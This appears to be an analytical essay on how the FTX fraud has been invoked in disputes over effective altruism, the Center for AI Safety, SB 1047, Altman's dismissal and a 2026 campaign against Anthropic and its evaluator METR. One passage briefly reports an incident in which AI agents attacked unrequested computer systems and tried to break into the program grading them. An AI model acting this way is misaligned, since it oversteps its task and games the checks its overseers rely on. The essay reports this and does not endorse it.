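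In early November 2022, as FTX was failing, a cryptocurrency trader asked Soares whether Bankman-Fried had stolen customers' money. Soares said he would be quite surprised. This gives Cowen's argument some support within technical AI safety, because Soares says he prides himself on reconciling conflicting evidence in his own field and failed to do so here. He had paid very little attention to the matter, though, and until that month he believed that Alameda had closed in 2018. He put much more thought into his published work on AI.

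Some people also had a reason to ignore the warnings. One person who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich. Soares's friend recalled people replying, in effect, that if sociopaths were going to hold power, they might as well be effective altruists. An early Alameda employee said Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement discouraged criticism from people who hoped to work in it. These are individual recollections, but they describe a familiar problem for any organization that depends on one donor.

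MacAskill did more than accept Bankman-Fried's support. In 2022 he offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. When Musk asked, "You vouch for him?", MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" A charity can reasonably take money from someone it has doubts about, but a personal recommendation encourages others to stop asking questions. Given what MacAskill had heard in 2018, vouching for Bankman-Fried seems a worse lapse of judgment than failing to detect the fraud.

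Semafor, in which Bankman-Fried had invested, also reported the argument, in defense of the trustees, that a charity lacked the expertise to weigh such allegations, which were a matter for journalists and regulators. But about two years after the dispute at Alameda, the Centre for Effective Altruism had another reason to look into its donors, when prosecutors charged one of them, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo, with failing to maintain adequate controls against money laundering. The Centre then said it would develop a policy for checking all donors and had hired an outside firm to research those who gave more than $20,000 a year. Its leaders therefore knew that a wealthy cryptocurrency donor could become a serious problem.

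### What the official inquiries examined

Effective Ventures, the Centre's parent charity, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Zach Robinson, who ran the charity's American branch, announced in *EV updates* that the firm had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the fraud. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, noted that the three insiders who testified against Bankman-Fried at trial all said that only they and Bankman-Fried had known. Their testimony supports Mintz's finding and is independent of the investigation that Effective Ventures paid for.

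Few critics had claimed that the leaders knew about the fraud. Soon after the collapse, Kerry Vaughan, who had friends among Alameda's early staff, publicized the 2018 departures in a discussion of *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, but explicitly did not accuse anyone at the fund of knowing about a crime. The harder question is how the leaders responded to the earlier warnings. Effective Ventures published no details on this, citing confidentiality and legal privilege.

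In *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership*, Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the charity's board, called for a public investigation by outsiders. She wrote that some leaders had seen warning signs and that the movement had not dealt with its mistakes. The post *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* criticized Mintz for looking narrowly at the charity's legal risk, though its author later thought the inquiry had been slightly broader. Robinson rejected a further inquiry in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*. He noted that the Mintz investigation and related work had cost more than $750,000 in legal fees, and argued that people with useful information would have little incentive to share it. Both points may be true, but without a public account, outsiders must rely on journalists and on what the leaders say about themselves.

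The British regulator, the Charity Commission (2024), also investigated and found no improper conduct by the trustees of Effective Ventures' British branch. But it found that two of them had connections with the FTX Foundation, and that it was not always clear which organization they were acting for. The charity had no formal process for identifying conflicts of interest.

Robinson described more basic failures. In 2022 some of the charity's projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. Effective Ventures housed about a dozen projects, but in mid-2022 its only staff lawyer had just started. It now checks the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000, though Robinson doubts that these checks would have uncovered the fraud. Finding it probably required expert financial audits.

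These failures best support a modest version of Cowen's argument. Even without suspecting a crime, the charity's managers could have seen that they should not spend money they had not received. Better rules would have reduced the damage even if nobody had become a better judge of character. The former Alameda employee reached a similar conclusion and recommended routine checks that do not depend on somebody first noticing a warning sign. Cowen's own preference for good institutions over finer predictions supports the same conclusion.

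### Which arguments about AI risk depend on trust

The warnings are a reason for more caution about decisions that rest on the personal judgment of the people who received them, such as which donors to endorse or which projects to fund. Doubts about their judgment are also a reason to give less weight to some of their forecasts, such as a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, because such a figure usually sums up many impressions that outsiders cannot check.

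Lower trust in the movement does not make AI any safer, however. Its leaders underestimated the harm that Bankman-Fried, a talented man with apparently good intentions, could do. That is the opposite of exaggerating danger, which is what critics usually conclude the movement does. If its leaders tend to make this kind of error, they may be too trusting of AI companies run by people who share their values.

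Other arguments do not require anyone to trust MacAskill, Beckstead, Karnofsky or Soares. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that intelligent machines could design still better ones, and readers can examine his premises for themselves. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described faults in machine-learning systems that engineers can look for and try to reproduce. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both experts on the technology, had not belonged to the movement when they began to warn of extinction. Any of these arguments could be wrong, but finding out requires evidence about AI, which the warnings about Alameda do not provide.

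## The Center for AI Safety and the OpenAI board dispute, 2023–2024

In 2023 and 2024, critics brought up the FTX scandal in two disputes in which people who worried about AI risk had some power. One involved the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had received money from Bankman-Fried and was campaigning for regulation. In the other, OpenAI's board, which included two people with ties to effective altruism, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. FTX had no known part in the dismissal, so commentators connected it to Bankman-Fried mainly through effective altruism.

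### FTX's payments to the Center for AI Safety

The machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks runs the Center, which started in April 2022. FTX paid it at least $6.5 million that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) places the payments between May and September.

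FTX probably supplied nearly all of the Center's income in its first year. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a summary of the Center's tax filing, lists income of $6.66 million for 2022. Open Philanthropy also awarded the Center $5.16 million that November, but this grant and FTX's money together far exceed the reported income, so the Center must have recorded most of Open Philanthropy's grant later. The Center had five employees and spent $817,000 in 2022, on projects that included a research workshop and a fellowship for philosophers. It had $5.9 million in assets at the end of the year, so it had probably not spent most of FTX's money when FTX failed.

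The Alignment Research Center, which had also left most of its grant unspent, had returned it by 2024, according to ARC's *Funding from FTX*. The Center for AI Safety refused a request from FTX's bankruptcy estate to account voluntarily for the payments, according to the estate's court filing. A telephone call in August 2023 and emails in early October did not settle the matter. The estate sent a formal request on 10 October, received no reply, and on 25 October asked the Delaware bankruptcy court for a subpoena to obtain documents about the payments, including any contracts.

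A subpoena of this kind forces an organization to hand over information and is not a finding of wrongdoing. An estate may only want to know whether a claim is worth pursuing. It is unclear whether the Center later repaid anything. The estate had until November 2024 to sue, but it recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, so it may have settled privately with the Center. Critics could fairly ask why a charity would not account for money that may have belonged to FTX's customers. But lawyers often advise clients to hold back documents when a lawsuit is likely, so the refusal is weak evidence that the Center had something to hide.

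### The statement on extinction risk

In May 2023 the Center published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it, including Altman, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement does not mention regulation or any other policy, which probably made it easier for people who disagreed about policy to sign. PYMNTS nonetheless described it as a call for greater regulation.

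FTX's money may have helped the Center become established enough to organize the statement, but by then Open Philanthropy was a larger donor, having awarded it $9.2 million. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records the $5.16 million grant of November 2022, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* records another $4.03 million in April 2023. Open Philanthropy added $1.87 million in October 2023 as an "exit grant" meant to cover about a year of operations, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*.

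The payments are much weaker evidence about the people who signed. FTX had paid the Center, not them, and signing a one-sentence statement required no money. Some signatories had their own financial interests. Altman ran one of the leading AI companies, and Anthropic's leaders had sold shares to Bankman-Fried. But to show that FTX's money produced the signatures, a critic would have to find people who changed their minds because of it. Hinton and Bengio began warning about extinction in 2023, after FTX had stopped paying anyone.

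A better criticism is that the Center chose the wording. A sentence about extinction draws attention to that danger and leaves out bias and surveillance, even if every signatory is sincere. Donors can influence which warnings the public hears by paying the organizations that collect signatures, without changing any expert's mind.

### Policy fellows in Washington

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) centered on that worry. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022 with nearly $3 million. Fellows worked for three senators leading the Senate's work on AI law and for Senator Richard Blumenthal,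 who had proposed requiring companies to get a license to develop advanced AI.

The article uses Bankman-Fried to identify effective altruism to readers, describing him as the disgraced founder who made the movement famous, but the money at issue is Moskovitz's. When it mentions the Center's statement on extinction, it cites Open Philanthropy's grant to the Center but not the larger sum from FTX. The FTX estate's request for a subpoena made that sum more widely known less than two weeks later.

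The critics Politico interviewed raised objections that did not depend on FTX. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias and misinformation, and that licensing would protect the companies already in the lead. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows should not work on laws in which their funders have an interest. Open Philanthropy had ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

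Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that strict rules for the most advanced models would burden large companies and help smaller rivals, a claim many experts disputed. He and Horizon's director also said that nobody screened fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. But Open Philanthropy had written in an August 2022 document that the program would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophes, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview.

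These questions about disclosure and influence are reasonable, and they would be just as pressing if FTX had never existed. Associating the fellows with a convicted fraudster makes the program sound worse but adds no evidence about what any fellow did.

### The fight over SB 1047

Opponents of regulation cited Bankman-Fried's money more directly in 2024, when California debated SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to guard against disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or the creation of biological weapons. It could also have made them liable for some of the harm other people did with their models. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's three co-sponsors.

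Brian Chau, who ran an advocacy group called Alliance for the Future, attacked the bill in a post on the blog From the New World. He called the Center "SBF-funded" and warned that an "extreme ideology" paid for by donors such as the "convicted FTX founder" might capture California. Chau made the same connection in *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, published in the magazine *Reason*. A passage reprinted by From the New World describes the AI safety movement as "heavily backed by billionaires like Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz". After the bill failed, Chau again described the Center as linked to Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn in another post on From the New World.

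The label "SBF-funded" was accurate for the Center's first year but misleading about who was supporting it in 2024. FTX had made its last known payment to the Center almost two years before the legislature's final votes, and the Center had since received $11 million from Open Philanthropy. The Center had also set up a separate organization for its lobbying after policymakers, including Wiener, approached it.

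Other opponents attacked the bill's backers without mentioning FTX. Garry Tan, head of the startup investor Y Combinator, answered a list of supporters with "EA just doing EA things", according to Fortune (2024). Dean Ball argued in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that the Center had written the bill "in all but name" and that Wiener had long-standing ties to effective altruists through their support for building more housing. He also suggested that people who help write regulations often hope for jobs enforcing them.

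Ball's most concrete evidence of self-interest concerned Gray Swan, a company that Hendrycks had co-founded. Sanjana Friedman of Pirate Wires had reported in July that the company sold AI safety compliance services, which the bill might create demand for. Hendrycks replied that he would sell his stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser, as Fortune later reported. The stake was a conflict of interest, and it is better evidence of self-interest than FTX's donations because Hendrycks stood to profit from the bill. It does not establish that he supported the bill for money. He has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 80%, and that belief would also give him a reason to want regulation.

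The bill's opponents also objected to its contents. Chau pointed out that developers could be liable when someone else modified their model or combined it with malicious software, and compared this to punishing a carmaker because a customer had mounted a machine gun on a car. Ball feared that no company would risk releasing a powerful model for anyone to download and alter. Chau also objected to a new state agency and to penalties for perjury. Wiener removed the agency and the criminal penalties in August. These changes affected the bill's merits, but someone judging it by who had funded the Center in 2022 would have had no reason to consider them.

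The bill also had supporters beyond effective altruist donors. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed it, and the Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Among the AI companies, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it and Musk's xAI supported it, as Astral Codex Ten recounts. Anthropic, in which FTX had invested $500 million, hesitated over an early version and came out in favor only after Wiener had taken its suggestions into account. That hesitation would be surprising if FTX's money had been directing AI policy.

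Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying that a California law on the subject might be justified but had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Democrats on the House Science Committee thought the bill focused on extreme, hypothetical dangers and largely ignored demonstrable ones. In a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Nathan Calvin of the Center's lobbying arm replied that catastrophic threats might arrive quickly. They disagreed about how likely such catastrophes are and what a law can do about them, and knowing who funded the Center does not settle either question.

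### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, two weeks after a jury convicted Bankman-Fried. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its charter gave the directors a duty to humanity rather than to investors. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and gave no details. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Within five days he was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had opposed him had left the board.

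Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* lists six directors. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The other three were Helen Toner, a think tank researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora. Toner and McCauley had worked in the effective altruism movement. They, D'Angelo and Sutskever formed the majority that removed Altman.

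Commentators quickly connected the dismissal to FTX. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, began with the coincidence that two startups founded by men named Sam had imploded in successive Novembers. Roberts called the two men "wildly different" and admitted that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed, but predicted that it would become less popular anyway. Roberts also quoted Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who wrote that "if this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is a mocking name for people who want to slow AI down.)

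Other commentators soon dropped Armstrong's "if". Spiked's *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism* (2023) described a board "committed only to serving the EA cult". On the *All-In* podcast, the investor David Sacks, who later advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, predicted that the failed dismissal would "put the nail in the coffin of the EA movement". All-In Predictions (2025), a site that tracks the podcast's forecasts, has marked the prediction wrong.

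Semafor offered the most specific version of the theory, reporting that three of the six directors had deep ties to effective altruism and that Sutskever's views were generally sympathetic to it. The journalist Garrison Lovely checked this in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*. Lovely agreed about Toner and McCauley, and rejected OpenAI's earlier statement that none of its directors were effective altruists. The evidence of D'Angelo's ties was thin. He had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, but his name had never appeared on the movement's main online forum, where Toner's appeared 87 times and McCauley's 24. Lovely also objected that worrying about superintelligent machines is not enough to make Sutskever a sympathizer, since Alan Turing worried about them too.

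### White's criticism and Alexander's defense

Molly White, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, faulted both sides of the OpenAI dispute in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*. White compared effective altruism with effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, and called both a "thin philosophical veneer" over the ordinary impulses of Silicon Valley.

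White mainly argued that effective altruism and accelerationism can each justify nearly anything. Like Torres, White thought effective altruism could excuse harmful jobs and even a massive fraud, and added that it could justify hiring servants, because housework takes time away from earning. Accelerationists, in White's view, can dismiss any safeguard because it delays a technology that might save lives. White shared Gebru's complaint about distraction from present harms, but applied it to accelerationists too, since both groups treat extremely powerful AI as imminent. As evidence of insincerity, White cited Bankman-Fried, who enjoyed a philanthropist's reputation without seeming to give much away, and the investor Marc Andreessen, an accelerationist who owns three mansions in Malibu.

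White's charge fits Bankman-Fried better than it fits OpenAI's board. Toner and McCauley held no shares in the company. Their decision disrupted a planned sale of employee stock that valued the company at $86 billion, and they lost their seats as a result. They may have been wrong, but greed doesn't explain their decision well. White conceded that some effective altruists live modestly and give away much of their income, and warned readers not to treat the argument about AI as a contest between these two movements.

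Scott Alexander answered critics of effective altruism in the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*. He wrote that they talked as if the movement had done only two things, endorse Bankman-Fried and bungle the dismissal of Altman. He estimated that it had also saved about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria, and was saving about 50,000 more each year. By comparison, ending gun violence, AIDS and melanoma in the United States and preventing an attack on the scale of 11 September would together save about 44,000 people a year. Alexander argued that any movement that does many things will have scandals, and that these two were "comparatively minor" next to the lives saved.

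This is a good answer to people who say that effective altruism has achieved nothing, but it is less useful for judging AI safety, because malaria nets cannot show whether the movement's work on AI has done more good than harm. When Pablo (2023) shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member called elifland made the related objection that a defense of the whole movement has to show that its work on catastrophic and long-term risks has been good for the world, since surveys suggest that most of its leaders and most committed members consider those risks the most important cause.

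Alexander's list of achievements in AI shows how difficult that is. It includes a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which OpenAI's safety team developed and which made ChatGPT possible. Someone who thinks AI companies are moving recklessly fast might count that as a harm. The list also includes winning two seats on OpenAI's board and holding "majority control of OpenAI for one wild weekend". Alexander was partly joking, and admitted to blurring the line between effective altruism and worry about AI. But defenders who credit the movement with the board majority have little basis for objecting when critics blame the movement for how that majority behaved.

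### Evidence about the directors' motives

OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal and published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board. It found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The summary is not neutral evidence, because Altman was back in charge when OpenAI released it and the company did not publish the full report. But if OpenAI had wanted to blame the dismissal on ideology, it would have had no reason to publish a finding that blamed a breakdown of trust instead.

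Toner gave more detail on a podcast that May. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. By her account, safety mattered to the decision because it was one of the subjects on which the directors thought Altman had misled them.

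Sutskever's testimony is the strongest evidence against the theory of an effective altruist coup. He had little reason to defend the other directors, because he had publicly regretted his part in Altman's dismissal within three days. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023) reproduces his statement of regret. In October 2025 he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, which accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year.

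Other evidence suggests that beliefs about AI did matter. Employees who demanded the board's resignation complained that the directors had called destroying the company "consistent with the mission". Few corporate directors would say that. People who fear an AI catastrophe might say it more readily, though OpenAI's charter already committed its directors to putting humanity before the company. Sutskever also testified that during the crisis the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He opposed the idea and recalled that Toner supported it most. The discussion came after Altman's dismissal, so it is better evidence of whom some directors trusted than of why they dismissed him.

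Effective altruism also influenced who sat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy gained a seat through its early support for the company, and Toner later took that seat. If either she or McCauley had sided with Altman, the six directors would have split evenly, but the two women could not have removed him without Sutskever and D'Angelo. D'Angelo kept his place on the board that Altman returned to, alongside the economist Larry Summers, who has said that he believes in effective altruism. The movement explains part of the board's membership and perhaps its willingness to put the company at risk, but the directors' complaints about Altman's honesty better explain the decision to remove him.

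### Whether FTX and OpenAI make a pattern

Lovely observed that the OpenAI dispute was almost the reverse of FTX. Bankman-Fried answered to nobody, and Alameda's managers tried to force him out in 2018 over his dishonesty but lacked the power to do it. Altman answered, at least formally, to a board, which removed him when a majority lost confidence in him. Critics blamed effective altruists after FTX for ignoring reports that a successful founder was dishonest, and a year later they blamed two effective altruists for acting on such reports.

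In both episodes, people from the movement relied too much on their opinion of one man and prepared too little for what would follow. The Future Fund's staff had no plan for losing their only donor. OpenAI's directors dismissed a popular chief executive without first securing the support of employees or investors, and did not explain themselves afterward. Lovely recommended that the movement put less faith in heroic individuals and more in strong institutions, but also noted that OpenAI's unusual structure was designed to be such an institution and still failed.

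Poor preparation is very different from fraud, and two cases are too few to show that effective altruists run organizations worse than other people do. Commentators also chose these cases because they had gone badly. To find out whether the movement's organizations fail unusually often, they would have had to count the ones that ran without incident, which seldom appeared in the news.

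## The 2026 campaign against Anthropic and effective altruism

In September 2026 critics again brought up Bankman-Fried in US politics, this time to argue against Anthropic. During the fight over California's AI bill, critics had mainly cited the money he gave to the Center for AI Safety. The new critics focused more on motives, saying that Anthropic and its allies warned of catastrophe in order to control the AI industry. They treated his investment in the company as a sign of its leaders' character.

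### The setting in September 2026

The quarrel followed that summer's OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that a more capable swarm might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also thought that AI was now speeding up the development of its successors.

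Amodei proposed slowing down in three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators "employee-like access" and let them work inside the company, as supervisors sometimes do at banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, as an example of a suitable evaluator.

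President Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. According to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, his administration feared losing ground to China and upsetting a stock market that AI companies had lifted. In mid-September the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military. He was probably referring to Anthropic's refusal earlier in the year to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, has called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini describes such attacks as an attempt to discredit public worry about AI before it leads to legislation.

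The officials were repeating an older charge. In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed dislike of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

A memo that circulated in the White House in late September directed the charge at Amodei personally. According to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and listed Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, though MacAskill and Ord founded the movement. The family connection in the memo is real. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. The adviser also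 mentioned Bankman-Fried without linking him to the beliefs that the memo attacks, but readers who remembered the fraud could make that link themselves.

### Strom's "godfather" column

Strom (2026) argued from association at greater length in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, published on the conservative site HotAir on 18 September. He argued that Amodei, Bankman-Fried and nearly everyone in AI safety came from the same small circle.

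Strom was right that much of Anthropic's original funding came from a round Bankman-Fried led. But "godfather" suggests continuing power, and by Amodei's account Bankman-Fried had no vote or board seat. FTX's estate sold the last of his shares in 2024. The term fits Jaan Tallinn better, since he led the first round.

The "spiritual" half of the headline has the order of events wrong. Amodei helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, three years before Bankman-Fried founded FTX. Bankman-Fried's first cause was farm animal welfare, and in early 2022 he still put pandemics ahead of AI. Anthropic's founders already held their ideas about AI safety when he invested.

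Strom also wrote that the organizations supporting Amodei's proposals were a "clan" with shared financial interests, whose independence was "entirely made up". Crozier (2026) had made a similar charge the day before in the *Washington Examiner* article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. The charge has some truth in it, because Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic and both give money to AI safety organizations, so some of the field's donors would profit if the company did well. That is a reason to check what those organizations say about Anthropic. To show that their independence is fake, a critic would need an example of a group that changed its position to suit the company or its investors. Strom did not give one, and said he would leave the investigative research to somebody else.

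### The New York Post article on METR

The column followed a more influential *New York Post* article, *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026). Barrabi wrote that METR claimed to be independent but had its roots in effective altruism, whose followers once included Bankman-Fried, "one of Anthropic's biggest early investors".

That sentence is correct that METR grew out of effective altruism, that Bankman-Fried belonged to the movement, and that he invested in Anthropic. But it doesn't show that METR takes orders from Anthropic or ever took money from Bankman-Fried. The same reasoning would connect Anthropic to GiveWell, which evaluates malaria charities and is also close to the movement.

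METR has a more direct connection to FTX because it began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which had a grant from the FTX Future Fund. A critic could reasonably mention this, but it matters little because the Center voluntarily returned the money.

The story changed as it spread. Barrabi wrote that Amodei had found a team that could "regulate AI". A day later, the political influencer Eagleman (2026), in *The New York Post just named the group Silicon Valley wants*, told followers that Silicon Valley wanted METR "in charge of AI". Amodei had proposed that evaluators observe, test and report, which would give them no authority over a company. Eagleman also wrote that the government would shut down a bank that hired its friends as auditors, which is a fair comparison, and Amodei had brought up bank supervision himself.

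The *Post* had already attacked effective altruism in an article alleging that the movement had placed 80 journalists in major newsrooms. A blogger replied in *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece*, conceding that Bankman-Fried had committed fraud but arguing that bad acts done for a cause do not make it wrong, just as Christians' burning of heretics does not disprove Christianity. This answers people who use the fraud to refute the movement's ideas, but not the worry about METR, which is about who checks whom. One reader who donates to the movement's charities agreed that the *Post* article was terrible but added that effective altruists tend to be intolerant of criticism.

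### Whether METR is independent of Anthropic

The most detailed case against METR, Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), does not depend on Bankman-Fried. Gyges flatly answers no, citing METR's people, money and lack of power.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building shared with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argued that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit. The disclosure weakens the claim about motive, which requires a hidden interest. But the conflict remains, because people find it hard to write a damaging report about their friends even when the friendship is public.

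The financial ties are less direct. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges valued in the millions of dollars. An evaluator has to use the models, so the main danger is that a company might withdraw this access after a bad review. METR also received $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The money came from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspected that these funders had expected the money to reach METR, but admitted being unable to prove it.

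METR's lack of power is the most serious problem. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic lets METR in voluntarily and can ask it to leave. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but some information could help criminals or competitors if published. That is a good reason for some redactions, but it also gives Anthropic a way to hide embarrassing findings.

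METR's publications about Anthropic are better evidence of whether METR is independent than its staff's friendships are. Anthropic says it worked with METR on several reviews of its risk reports over the past year. Reviews that agreed with Anthropic would be weak evidence of independence, because a captured evaluator could also write them. METR's independence would face a much harder test if it found something that should delay an important product and Anthropic wanted the finding redacted.

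Anthropic's second evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has different conflicts of interest. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture is a large outside firm with no roots in effective altruism. But it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay it. Under Anthropic's own standard, an evaluator should not own shares in a company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government funding would be better than paying evaluators directly.

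Several evaluators with different conflicts of interest would help, since they are less likely to overlook the same things. Fully answering Gyges's complaint about power would require a law giving evaluators a right of access that the company cannot take away.

### Who funds the Innovation Council

On 17 September the Innovation Council, an advocacy group that supports Trump's AI policy, posted a quotation accusing Amodei of "copying literally the exact same tactics" as Bankman-Fried to win a "regulatory monopoly". The group added that Bankman-Fried, a convicted fraudster, had led Anthropic's $580 million funding round in 2022. Strom reproduced the post in his column.

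The Council has not revealed who funds it. US law allows nonprofits of its type to keep their donors secret, and the Council's leader, former White House deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich, does not plan to name them, according to ArcaMax. The group promised at its March 2026 launch to spend $100 million on the midterm elections. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no trace of such spending by June. A political committee linked to the group had closed, and a promotional video had 15 views. A Council spokesperson replied that earlier reports about its spending remained accurate.

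Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, found a Utah company filing that listed three directors of the Innovation Council. Two are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the investment firm that Sacks founded, and the third appears to be a fundraiser who manages Vice President JD Vance's donor relations. Craft said that it had not donated to the Council and was not involved with it, and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. In August the Council sponsored a policy event where Emil Michael spoke.

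By Strom's reasoning, these connections would make the Council a front for venture capitalists who want fewer rules. The connections don't prove that, just as METR's don't prove that it works for Anthropic. But the Council is a poor judge of other people's hidden interests because it tells the public much less about its money than METR does.

### The comparison with Bankman-Fried's lobbying

The Council's charge could be true whatever its motives. Bankman-Fried did lobby for regulation of his own industry. In 2022 he supported the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, a Senate bill that would have put much of crypto trading under the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission and required exchanges to register and protect customers' assets. Others in the industry objected that the bill and a set of standards he proposed that October could cripple decentralized exchanges, which run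 on software without a central operator and competed with FTX. The bill never became law. After the collapse, Bankman-Fried told Kelsey Piper that his support for regulation had been public relations.

Anthropic has asked for more, and in a different field. It first supported state laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI companies to disclose how they manage risks. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. According to The Decoder, Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough and wanted qualified outsiders to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a dangerous model, much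 as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed legal limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

| | Bankman-Fried on crypto, 2022 | Anthropic on AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main request | Federal oversight of crypto exchanges | Compulsory outside tests, with power to block models |
| Competitors at risk | Decentralized exchanges | Developers that cannot easily afford the tests or are trying to catch up |
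| Cost to the company itself | Registration and rules on customers' assets | Tests, possible bans and slower progress on its own models |
| Political money | Tens of millions of dollars, some of it customers' money | $40 million from the company and $1 million from Amodei |

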